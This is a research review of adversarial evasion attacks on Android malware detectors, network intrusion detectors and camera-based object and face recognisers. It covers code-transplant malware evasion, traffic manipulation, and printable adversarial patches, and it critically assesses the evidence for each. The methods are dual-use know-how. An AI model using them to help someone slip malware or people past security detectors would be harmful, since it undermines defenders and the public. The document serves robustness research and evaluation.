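Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They counted an app as benign if none of the antivirus scanners on the website VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and they dropped everything in between. They trained the detectors on a random two thirds of the apps and tested them on the rest. They chose not to split the apps by date because an older detector can miss newer malware even without an adversarial attack.

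They attacked two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. DREBIN works like the detector in the five-feature example, with features such as permissions, web addresses and components. If a few harmless-looking features have large negative weights, an attacker needs only those few. Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN by Demontis and colleagues, caps the size of every weight, so the attacker has to change more features.

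The cap reduces detection even when nobody attacks. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN caught 5,330 and the hardened detector, Sec-SVM, caught 4,108, so Sec-SVM missed about three times as many. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute its weaker performance partly to the defence and partly to minor difficulties in training it. They attacked each detector using only the malicious apps it had caught.

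The attacker in this experiment knows everything about the detector. The method takes pieces of code from benign apps, along with everything they depend on, and transplants them into the malware. It puts the new code behind a condition that is never true, so the code never runs and should not disturb the malicious part. A detector that analyzes the app without running it still picks up the benign features. The attack adds the most useful pieces first. The low-confidence version stops as soon as the score turns negative, while the high-confidence version continues until the score is well inside the range of real benign apps.

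| Detector and margin | Apps attacked | Built without errors | Built apps that evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, low | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN, high | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, low | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, high | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

Most transplants took less than 100 seconds, and none took more than 2,000. In 2025, Cortellazzi and colleagues reported the attack on a different set of 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018. They again concluded that attackers could produce thousands of evasive apps.

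The 100% evasion rate excludes apps that the software failed to build. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs in their program-analysis tool and see no theoretical obstacle. Excluding those apps is fair if the question is whether evasion is possible, but an attacker would get a finished app only 73% to 90% of the time. The build rate is also lower for Sec-SVM and for the larger margin, both of which require more features. So the hardening did hinder the attacker, though much less than its designers had hoped.

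### Why counting features overstated Sec-SVM's strength

Demontis and colleagues measured the attacker's effort by the number of features changed, and by that measure Sec-SVM is clearly stronger. But that number doesn't determine how much work a malware author has to do.

Suppose an attacker has to lower a score by 2.0. Without a cap on the weights, one feature with a weight of −2.1 is enough. With weights capped at 0.2, the attacker needs at least ten features. If each transplanted piece of code brings five useful features, the cap raises the number of features needed from one to ten, but the number of transplants only from one to two.

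Pierazzi and colleagues observed roughly this. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features than evading DREBIN, but the resulting apps had overall statistics similar to those of the apps that evaded DREBIN, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. Although side effects can spoil an attack on one feature, they can also add many of the features the attacker wants at once.

### Whether the altered apps still worked

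Pierazzi and colleagues argued that code that never runs can't change what an app does, and checked that altered apps installed and started on an emulator. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) tested this much more thoroughly by running the published attack on 100 malicious apps. At first, only four apps could be built when the attack targeted DREBIN, and none when it targeted Sec-SVM, because the transplant tool couldn't handle the condition that guards the new code. Those four installed but failed when started.

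After Scano and colleagues adjusted the condition, all 100 apps built successfully and evaded detection. But none of the 50 that they ran on a phone worked, because Android rejected faulty classes that the tool had added. After a second fix, all 50 ran without crashing. They then compared the system functions that each app called before and after the attack. The paper's results table lists 32 of the 50 apps as passing this comparison, but its text gives 38.

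Some of the problems may come from running an old attack with newer software on a newer phone. The comparison also produces some false alarms because the monitoring tool sometimes fails to record a call. Even so, the result casts serious doubt on the claim that adding dead code preserves an app's behaviour by construction.

The attack also had larger side effects than estimated. The estimates were 5.0 changed features on average against DREBIN and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, but the attack actually changed 20.7 and 26.6. The estimates included only the chosen pieces of code, not what the tool imported to support them.

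Scano and colleagues therefore designed an attack with much smaller edits, which hides suspicious features as well as adding benign ones. It keeps a matrix **E** that records how every available edit changes every feature. For a detector with weights *w*, the product $w^\top E$ gives the effect of each edit on the score, side effects included. In the five-feature example, the attacker has two edits, the settings screen and the map with its location request:

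$$w^\top E = (-1.2,\; -0.9 + 0.7) = (-1.2,\; -0.2)$$

Before building anything, the attacker can see that the map is hardly worth adding. Working out such effects in advance was fairly easy for DREBIN, because Scano and colleagues could match the names of the features to the edits. Pierazzi and colleagues had thought such predictions generally infeasible.

The new attack evaded both detectors every time. It changed an average of 1.0 feature against DREBIN and 6.2 against Sec-SVM, as few as a feature-space attack changed when it could set each feature freely. Of 50 apps tested, 46 still behaved as before, and Scano and colleagues trace the other four to problems with their tools. These results come close to meeting the sufficient condition, under which any attack that works on the numbers also works on the object.

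But they also relaxed the constraints in Γ. They do not require the attack to survive cleaning steps, because no machine learning malware detector they know of performs them, and they do not require plausibility, because nobody has tested whether human analysts find transplanted code less suspicious. Both reasons reasonably describe current practice. But if a defender started removing dead code, Γ would change and the attack might fail.

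The small edits also partly worked on commercial scanners. On average, 27% of the roughly 70 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. Signing the apps again with a different certificate, without the edits, reduced the figure to 22%, so most of the drop came from the edits.

### Whether network traffic is harder to disguise

A network intrusion detector describes each connection, or flow, by features such as its duration, the number of packets and the time between them, and raises an alarm if the flow looks like an attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that the constraints on real traffic make evasion far harder than it is with images.

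Some of their reasons concern which vectors real traffic can produce. An attacker can't make a flow last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. The victim's machine determines the size and timing of its own replies. If the attacker alters the wrong field in a packet's header, the destination discards the packet, and altering the packet's contents may disable the attack it carries. These limits count against the sufficient condition, since many changes that seem valid as numbers correspond to no working traffic. They don't show that the detector is safe, because the attacker needs only one working flow that evades it.

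Their other reasons, which concern what the attacker can know, seem stronger. An outsider doesn't know which features the detector uses, and the detector sends its alarms to the security team, so the attacker doesn't learn whether an attempt succeeded. An evasive flow may therefore exist that the attacker has no way to find. Malware authors are in a much better position because they can submit an app to a scanner and see the result, as Scano and colleagues did.

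elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining helps. They trained three kinds of detector on a public set of network traffic and retrained them every day. Standard gradient attacks on the feature vectors sharply reduced accuracy when the attacker used the current model's gradients. When the attacker used gradients that were one day old, accuracy was back above 90%, although the retraining data contained no adversarial examples. Accuracy remained stable after a second day.

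The experiment covers only three days and one dataset, and elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that adversarial examples can survive an update. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker with outdated information may do much worse than one with the perfect knowledge that Pierazzi and colleagues assumed.

elShehaby and Matrawy discuss three attacks that come closer to being practical, and find a catch in each:

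- Apruzzese and colleagues add between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets, which requires no knowledge of the detector. But the padding can make the traffic easier to detect, and the attacker won't find out.
- In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025), Ennaji and colleagues infer the detector's behaviour from response times, processor use and dropped packets. These signals also vary with network load and hardware, and watching them for a long time increases the risk of discovery.
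- Debicha and colleagues train a stand-in model on traffic recorded by infected machines, then adjust the duration, packet count and byte count of their own traffic to fool it. Their experiment gives the attacker half of the target's training data, which a real attacker is unlikely to have.

Tan and colleagues have made more progress with live traffic. Their method, described in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial networks, works within the limit that attackers can alter only their own outgoing packets, as they send them. It predicts the flow's features and uses the prediction to choose the next change. It evaded most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time, so protocol rules alone don't prevent evasion. However, according to the same paper, attacks of this kind need training data that resembles the victim's network, so knowledge is again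 the main obstacle.

Another approach is to choose a feature mapping that the attacker can reverse. A framework called PANDA does this by turning packets into greyscale images, so gradient attacks from image research can be applied to traffic. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports two detectors that identify the resulting traffic with scores of at least 0.99 on every measure. Traffic designed to evade these detectors as well would be a harder test.

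*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* also credits Pierazzi and colleagues with explaining why feature-space success rates systematically overestimate real ones. They do so only when Ω is too loose. The opposite happened with Sec-SVM, where counting features made real attacks look harder than they were.

Many researchers still use altered vectors as a substitute for real traffic. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), for example, moves the changeable features of an attack flow towards μ, the average of the benign flows:

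$$x'(\varepsilon) = x + \varepsilon(\mu - x)$$

The paper also restricts the result to a plausible range. But feature values that are each plausible can still be impossible in combination, and an average may not describe any real flow. If half of the benign flows have 2 packets and the other half have 100, the average is 51, which matches none of them.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) interpret such a test more carefully. They alter features without checking whether a network protocol would allow the result. They treat a successful evasion as a weakness of the model and don't claim that an attacker could send the traffic.

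## What printing, lighting and cameras do to an adversarial pattern

The side effects in the malware examples came with the borrowed code, whereas those of a printed pattern come from the printer, the lighting and the camera, and differ from one video frame to the next. Attackers therefore look for a pattern that works despite these changes. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes three standard techniques. The *non-printability score* penalises colours that a printer can't produce, *total variation* penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and *expectation over transformation* tests the pattern under many simulated viewing conditions during the search.

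### Colours, paper and folds

An image file can specify any mixture of red, green and blue, but a printer can produce only some of those colors. Two vivid greens can both print as the same duller green, which removes any contrast between them that the attack relied on.

To find out which colours their inkjet printer could produce, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour range and photographed it. The photo contained at least 10,000 distinct colours, which they reduced to a set *P* of 30 to save computing time. Their non-printability score for a pixel of colour *c* is the product of its distances to all the colours in the set:

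$$NPS(c) = \prod_{p \in P} |c - p|$$

The score is zero if *c* is in the set, and the score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), a paper on hiding people from detectors, uses only the distance to the nearest printable colour:

$$NPS(c) = \min_{p \in P} |c - p|$$

The two versions can rank shades differently. Suppose a printer can produce only three shades of grey, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shades 0.35 and 0.95 are both 0.15 away from the nearest printable one, so the minimum gives both a score of 0.15. The product gives 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.45 ≈ 0.010 for the first and 0.75 × 0.45 × 0.15 ≈ 0.051 for the second, five times as much. If the printer uses the nearest shade, the error is the same in both cases, so the minimum seems the better measure of printing error.

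Printers also shift the colours they can produce. Sharif and colleagues recorded the colour the printer produced for each colour they requested, then requested whichever one would print closest to the colour they wanted. This works if the printer makes the same error every time. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, used a colour 3D printer whose errors varied from print to print, so they looked for patterns that tolerate random colour errors. Another option is to use black and white. *Ti-Patch* (2024), a paper on fooling software that rates video quality, notes that these print with less distortion.

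The material matters too. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, attached printed paper signs to a real stop sign and drove towards them. The detector recognised even the unaltered paper signs later than it did a real sign. They attributed this to the prints being smaller and blurrier and reflecting less light. Glossy paper can instead reflect too much light, hiding part of the pattern.

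Flat prints also change shape when somebody wears them. On a sticker wrapped around a forehead, a strip that faces the camera keeps its full width, but one turned 60° away looks half as wide. Folds in cloth distort the pattern more, because they hide some strips completely and bring together parts that were far apart.

### Placement, distance and angle

Glasses sit in a slightly different position each time someone puts them on. In the earlier worked example, an attacker changed every pixel value by 3, each in the direction that lowered the match score, and the score fell by 0.43. If those directions vary irregularly from pixel to pixel, moving the whole pattern by one pixel makes about half of the changes raise the score instead, and nearly all of the 0.43 drop disappears. Sharif and colleagues allowed for this by randomly shifting the frames by up to three pixels and rotating them by up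 to four degrees during the search for a pattern.

The farther the person is from the camera, the fewer pixels show the pattern. The glasses cover about 6.5% of the aligned face, or roughly 800 pixels of a 112 × 112 crop. If the camera records the face at only 40 × 40 pixels, about 100 of those show the glasses. The software enlarges the face to 112 × 112, but that can't restore the lost detail.

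Fine detail disappears first. A row of four pixels might have the values 0, 255, 0, 255. From twice as far away, each camera pixel covers two of them and records their average, so the row becomes 127.5, 127.5 and the stripes disappear. A gradual change survives better. The row 0, 85, 170, 255 becomes 42.5, 212.5, which still runs from dark to light.

A tiny change of scale can defeat an ordinary adversarial image. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) describes a picture of a cat, altered so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 undid the attack. On a picture 300 pixels wide, that moves the edge pixels by only 0.3 of a pixel.

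When the wearer turns their head, the pattern on the frames appears narrower in the image, by 13% at 30° and by half at 60°, and the nose eventually hides the far side of the frames. A flat sign is simpler because all of it is visible from any angle in front.

### Light, noise and compression

Lighting changes the contrast within a pattern as well as its brightness. Suppose two neighbouring areas of the frames have brightness values of 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In light half as strong, they become 0.3 and 0.45, so the difference shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15. In light twice as strong, both exceed the maximum, so the camera records 1.0 for each and the difference disappears. Sharif and colleagues avoided extreme lighting by photographing people in a room without exterior windows. *Ti-Patch* instead varies the brightness at random during the search.

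The camera sensor adds noise. For *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78.26% of the pixels changed between consecutive photos, and the largest change averaged about 75 out of 255.

Random noise mostly cancels out, so it does not necessarily defeat an attack that changes each pixel by 3. If the 37,632 changes in the worked example went in random directions, they would typically move the score by only about 0.43/√37,632, or 0.002. Noise ten times as strong would move it by about 0.02. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel is therefore a much smaller obstacle than a shift or a blur, which disrupts all the changes systematically.

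*Ti-Patch* also lists compression, which happens after capture, as a threat to a patch. JPEG stores gradual changes fairly accurately but rounds off fine ones, often to zero, so it tends to remove the same detail that distance does.

Total variation steers the search away from such detail. For a pattern *r* with pixels $r_{i,j}$, it is

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

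Along a single row, this is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The stripes 0, 255, 0, 255 score 765, while the gradual row 0, 85, 170, 255 scores 255. Sharif and colleagues wanted smooth frames partly for appearance and partly because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately.

They combined both penalties with the attack itself:

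$$\min_r\ \sum_{x \in X} \text{loss}(x+r) + \lambda_1\,TV(r) + \lambda_2\,NPS(r)$$

*X* is a set of photos of the attacker, and the loss is low when the network gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. They set λ₁ to 0.15 and λ₂ to 0.25, which worked well, but a broad search for better values would have taken too much computation. Neither penalty is a strict limit, so the search will still produce a sharp edge or an unprintable colour if that lowers the loss enough.

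Researchers still use both penalties. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), for example, applies them to patches meant to fool the cameras in unstaffed shops.

### What cropping and alignment undo

Software makes the last changes, and some of them help the attacker. Cropping and alignment largely remove differences in distance and position, so the glasses appear in nearly the same place in every crop.

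Alignment can't recover detail that the camera never recorded or the side of the frames that the nose hides. It also blurs the pattern slightly, because it computes each new pixel from several old ones. An error in locating the eyes shifts the whole image, and the attacker's glasses may cause such errors if they cover some of the points that the software uses for alignment.

### Searching over many views at once

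Sharif and colleagues' sum over photos already asks for a pattern that works in more than one picture. Athalye and colleagues generalised the idea by simulating the views instead of collecting them. They call the method expectation over transformation. With *v* for one viewing condition, *V* for the range of conditions and *v*(*x*′) for the picture that reaches the network, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\Big[-\log P(y \mid v(x')) + \lambda\, d\big(v(x'),v(x)\big)\Big]$$

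The symbol 𝔼 means the average over *V*. The first term is small when the network gives the attacker's chosen label *y* a high probability. The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original under the same conditions, using a colour scale designed to match human perception.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so each step of the search estimates it from a random sample. For 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues rendered about 40 views per step, averaged the gradients and adjusted the colours slightly. Rendering is slow, so they reused up to 80% of the views from the previous step.

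The method needs a gradient for the colours on the object, while the network supplies one for the pixels in the picture. Once the view is fixed, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of colours on the object plus a constant, so

$$v(x) = Mx + b$$

where *M* records which part of the surface appears where. Multiplying the picture's gradient by the transpose of *M* then gives the gradient for the surface, as with the differentiable feature mappings described earlier.

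The range *V* can also include errors in printing. For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues included every rotation, and multiplied the brightness by 0.5 to 2 and each colour channel separately by 0.7 to 1.3. They also added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, or about 25 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

A pattern made to tolerate a wider range of conditions, such as movement and changes of scale as well as rotation, has to be more visible. *Ti-Patch* similarly notes that a patch optimised without random rotations can be more effective. No pattern can tolerate everything. If *V* included replacing every pixel with a random value, the pattern would have no effect. The method also does not guarantee that a pattern will work in conditions outside *V*, so a pattern may fail at dusk if *V* leaves out dim light.

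### What an average can hide

Suppose an attacker compares patterns at three viewing angles using the margin *f* from the earlier definitions, which is negative when the attack succeeds.

| Pattern | Left | Front | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +1 | +1 | −0.33 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |
| C | −6 | +1 | +1 | −1.33 |

An attacker who had only a view from the left would choose pattern A over B. B has a better average over the three angles and works at all of them. Pattern C has an even better average, although it fails from the front and the right as A does, because its large success on the left outweighs the two failures.

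Athalye and colleagues' formula reduces this problem by averaging the logarithm of a probability. If a margin *f* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^*f*), the average loss, −log *P*, is 0.31 for B and 0.88 for C, so the search selects B. Once the attack works at an angle, extra confidence there barely lowers the loss. However, a pattern that fails at one angle can still score slightly better than B. Margins of −6, −6 and +0.4 give an average loss of about 0.306, compared with 0.313 for B.

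The result also depends on how often each angle occurs. If the camera sees the left side 90% of the time and the other views 5% each, pattern A averages −2.6 and beats B. Pattern A may then suit somebody trying to unlock a door, who needs only one good frame. Somebody who wants to walk through a building unrecognised needs recognition to fail in every frame, so they would do better to minimise the worst margin than the average.

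### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

Athalye and colleagues developed their method during a debate about self-driving cars. In July 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that adversarial stop signs would be mostly harmless because a moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles. They altered photos of stop signs with three standard digital attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

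The strongest attack at close range cut the detection rate to 45% of the rate for unaltered prints. At 1.5 metres, the detector found altered prints at 96% of the unaltered rate. When the researchers drove towards larger printed signs, the detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball, but only in two frames. They suggested that a car could handle this by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

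The distance experiment is weaker evidence than those percentages suggest. The detector found only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so the 96% is the ratio of a 27% detection rate for altered prints to that 28%. Distance also didn't always help the detector. One attack, designed against a sign classifier, produced coarser patterns that worked better from further away, with relative detection falling from 70% at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres.

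The attacks were also not designed to work from different views. Nicolas Papernot, who studies adversarial examples, pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker would design a pattern to work at several angles, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self driving cars researchers are trying to hack the world they see*. Ian Goodfellow told Quartz that the altered signs did clearly interfere with the detector.

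OpenAI replied about a week after the paper appeared. Its researchers agreed that ordinary adversarial images fail when the view changes. But they optimised new ones over random scales, rotations and shifts, and these kept fooling the classifier.

Athalye and colleagues then extended the approach to solid objects. They 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photos from varied viewpoints. The classifier gave another wrong label in 16 photos and recognised the turtle in two. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 photos and gave another wrong label in 31. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The other wrong labels were often similar to the target, with the turtle sometimes labelled a revolver or a holster and the baseball labelled coffee.

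Lu and colleagues did not think this settled the matter for cars. Evtimov and colleagues had meanwhile used posters and stickers on real stop signs to fool sign classifiers. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Evtimov and colleagues' photos and videos. They reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

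They attributed this to the different pictures that a classifier and a detector receive. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each photo to the sign and shrunk it to 32 × 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself, and the boxes it draws are imprecise, so the pattern appears in a different place within the box each time.

The turtle was open to a similar objection. It was tested from all sides, but the search had covered only a narrow range of camera distances, and the turtle didn't have to escape a detector. The argument is much less reassuring about face recognition, because alignment standardises a face's size and position, roughly as the close crop did for the signs. In this respect a recogniser is an easier target than a stop-sign detector. The attack can also work while the face detector still finds the face, so the pattern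 only has to fool the recogniser.

In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had fooled detectors. They filmed stop signs from an approaching camera and searched for one pattern that would lower the detector's average score across frames from 12 videos. They also tried minimising the highest score, which worked slightly less well.

All three of their patterns hid the sign reliably when they pasted them into videos. When they printed the patterns and drove past, only the most extreme one had a clear effect. Faster R-CNN found that sign in 37% of frames and a real sign nearby in 74%. It found the signs with the other two patterns in 65% and 43% of frames, and the real signs near them in 58% and 48%. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed even digitally.

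In the same paper, Lu and colleagues compared faint and strong patterns by halving the resolution of the picture and then restoring its size. This undid all ten attacks built for a single photo. After the same treatment, one of the patterns built for many views still worked, and the detector found the sign in only 8 of 110 frames. The researchers suspect that faint patterns work by adding up many tiny effects, which small disturbances upset, while strong ones contain shapes that the network recognises. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a shift of one pixel cancelled thousands of tiny changes.

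Other researchers soon did better. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with printed stop signs, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) hid stop signs at varying distances and angles, using stickers as well as full posters. But the changes were large, and *ShapeShifter* acknowledges that a person would probably notice them, while still seeing a stop sign. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) says attacks on detectors need large changes partly because the camera must be able to capture them.

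Lu and colleagues were right that patterns designed for a single view mostly fail when the camera moves, and right about the difference between classifiers and detectors. But they were too optimistic in the title of their first paper, where they told readers not to worry.

### Patches that lost their effect after printing

Better printers did not close the gap between digital and printed patterns. Biton and colleagues generated patches for five objects (a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant) and printed them on an industrial machine that costs about $35,000. They recorded each detector's confidence that the object was present, as a score from 0 to 1.

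| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Printing the patches removed about four fifths of their effect on YOLOv3, as the average drop in confidence shrank from 0.41 to 0.08. With Faster R-CNN, it shrank from 0.21 to 0.05. The effect varied widely between objects. With a printed patch, YOLOv3's confidence in the cup fell from 0.97 to 0.58, but its confidence in the plant rose from 0.81 to 0.87.

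The digital attacks were fairly weak to begin with. At a detection threshold of 0.5, YOLOv3 would have missed only the cup and the plant, and Faster R-CNN would have missed nothing. Biton and colleagues used the default settings of a public software library and one camera position, so the results don't show how much an attacker could gain by tuning the patch to the printer.

They also compared the pixels of digital and printed patches and found that 99.34% differed. This figure overstates the effect of printing because it counts even the smallest difference, and 78.26% of pixels differed between repeated photos of an unchanged scene. The largest difference is more informative. It averaged 221 out of 255 for the printed patches, about three times the average for the repeated photos.

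An attacker can run the whole search in the real scene with a projector. The projector casts a patch onto the object, a camera photographs the result, the attack software updates the patch, and the cycle repeats. The attacker needs no model of inks or lighting because each photo already includes the errors they cause.

In the laboratory, with a single camera lens and YOLOv3, this lowered the detector's confidence to 0 for the stop sign, 0.16 for a small car, 0.26 for the plant and 0.15 for the cup. The printed versions left it at 1.00, 0.96, 0.86 and 0.65, respectively. Outdoors, against a newer detector, YOLOv4, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0 for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign.

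Some of this advantage may come from the projector's light rather than the better search. The projected patches changed the picture about four times as much as the printed ones, measured by the L2 norm, partly because light spilled beyond the patch. Brighter projectors also tended to work better, although the trend was not statistically significant.

The method has other limits:

- The object has to stay still, because the projector can't adjust the patch in real time. This rules out a person walking past a camera.
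- The attacker needs a clear line of sight and a suitable surface. On white, light grey and yellow cups the patch removed all of the detector's confidence, but on a blue cup it removed only 45%.
- Distance matters a great deal. The median drop in confidence was 0.65% at 0.5 metres and 76.53% at 1.5 metres, but beyond 1.5 metres the detector missed the object even without a patch.
- A projected patch is more conspicuous than a printed one.

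Biton and colleagues recommend printed patches for moving objects, so the projector doesn't solve the problem for somebody wearing glasses.

In the formal framework, the differences between the intended pixels and those the camera produces are side effects, η, which vary from frame to frame. Expectation over transformation means choosing the change δ* so that the attack works for most values of η.

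YOLOv3's average confidence was 0.55 with the digital patch and 0.88 with the printed one. Pierazzi and colleagues list η as 0 for the glasses, but if η were 0 for printed objects in front of a camera, the printed patch would have worked as well as the digital one.

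## What counts as proof that a physical attack works

Researchers say an attack "works in the physical world" after very different tests, from photographing a printed patch indoors to driving a production car past an altered road sign. The tests fall into roughly four grades, and success at each supports a different conclusion.

### Four grades of evidence

The lowest grade of proof is a *simulation*, a simulated physical attack on photos or in a virtual scene. Success shows that a pattern of this size and shape could exploit a weakness in the model. Printing and photographing a pattern usually weaken it, so if a thorough search finds no pattern that works in simulation, a printed one probably won't work either.

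In an *indoor test*, the researcher prints the pattern and photographs it. A success shows that the attack can still work after the pattern is printed and photographed in that room and at those distances, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

An *outdoor test across conditions* varies the distance, angle, light and perhaps camera movement. With enough trials, it gives a success rate for that object and that range of conditions. The researchers usually still run the model on their own computer.

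A *commercial test* uses a complete product, with its own camera and software for deciding what to do with each detection. A success shows that people who rely on the product are exposed. An attacker who knew more about the product might do better, so a failure shows only that this particular attack failed.

A higher grade of evidence can still be weaker on some points. For example, 300 indoor photos give a better estimate of a success rate than three drives past a road sign in a real car. Some experiments fall between grades. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, displayed patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities. They could swap patches without moving anything, which makes comparisons much fairer. But the patches weren't printed, and a screen gives off its own light, so the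 results don't carry over directly to a patch on a T-shirt.

### Whether any sticker would have done the same

A sticker can make a detector miss an object just by covering part of it. To find out what the adversarial pattern adds, researchers need a control sticker of the same size, in the same place, with an unoptimised pattern.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) studied decals meant to hide vehicles from drones. They rendered a 2-metre decal on three virtual vehicles in 2,534 views, and counted an attack as successful if the model detected the bare vehicle but missed the one with the decal. As a control, they used an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. Against the FCOS detector, the adversarial decal succeeded 5.3% of the time and the ordinary marking 4.9%. Across four detectors and two versions of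 the decal, the ordinary marking's success rate was between a third and nine tenths of the adversarial decal's.

A control can also strengthen the case for an attack. Shrestha and colleagues tested segmentation models too, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Against one of them, DeepLabv3, the adversarial decal succeeded 76.8% of the time and the ordinary marking only 17.3%. (That model had found just 27% of the bare vehicles to begin with, so the result covers a small part of the test set.)

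Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted patches onto car roofs in aerial photos. They measured mean average precision, which reflects how many objects a detector finds and how many false alarms it raises. An optimised patch lowered it from 56.2% to 6.0%, a loss of 50 points, but a random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20.0%, a loss of 36. Woo and Lee attribute the effect mainly to the optimised pattern rather than to the covering of the car, but for the roof patch, mean average precision suggests the opposite. The detector's confidence better supports their conclusion, as it fell by 73% with the optimised patch and by 29% with the random one.

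Woo and Lee credit the physical results in the same paper to an earlier one, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), in which Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patches on real cars and filmed them from above. Patches on the roof reduced the detector's average confidence by 25% to 80%, depending on the car and the light. But Du and colleagues compared the patched cars only with cars that had no patch. In their digital tests, random roof patches had reduced confidence by 29% in one scene and 51% in the other, so an ordinary sheet of paper might have produced much of the physical effect.

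### One viewpoint, a few frames, a convenient threshold

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photographed printed patches on seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 300 photos of each object to find out which positions a patch works from. Each patch was meant to make an image classifier give a particular wrong label.

They then compared the photos with two simulations from the same camera positions. One was a flat overlay, which warps the patch and pastes it onto the picture. The other was AdvScene itself, which builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from photos and attaches the patch to the object's surface. These are some of the success rates:

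| Distance and viewing angle | Photos | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All photos | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Testing only from the front, within a metre, would have given a success rate of about 63%, but the patch almost never worked from the side at the same distance. The flat overlay did not show this drop at all, although its overall average was only about six points too high.

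AdvScene is clearly better, but the close match between the two averages, 45.3% and 46.0%, overstates its accuracy because its overestimates beyond 3 metres partly cancel its underestimates elsewhere. Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% "consistency", which is 100% minus the gap between the averages. Two sets of pictures could score this well even if the attack succeeded in different pictures in each set. Yuan and Zhang sensibly limit their later conclusions to near and medium distances.

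A researcher who films an attack can choose which frames to show. A ten-second clip at 25 frames per second has 250 frames, so if the detector misses an object in only 5% of them, there are still about a dozen pictures of a successful attack to choose from. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its patches remain effective after printing and achieve high success rates in real scenes, but its physical evidence consists of example pictures, without counts or rates. The pictures show that the effect can survive printing, indoors and outdoors, on people and vehicles, but not how often it does. Zhu and colleagues also tested grey, white and random patches, but only digitally.

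Researchers can also be selective by leaving out whole experiments. Bagley and colleagues rightly criticise papers that present isolated successes, and they compared their own patches with a black screen and a patch of random noise. But when they tried the patches on detectors they hadn't designed them for, they left out the physical results because these were "not good enough to be reported". Those failures would have helped readers judge the threat. To their credit, they do show that their patches failed on real people in most of the positions and rotations they tried.

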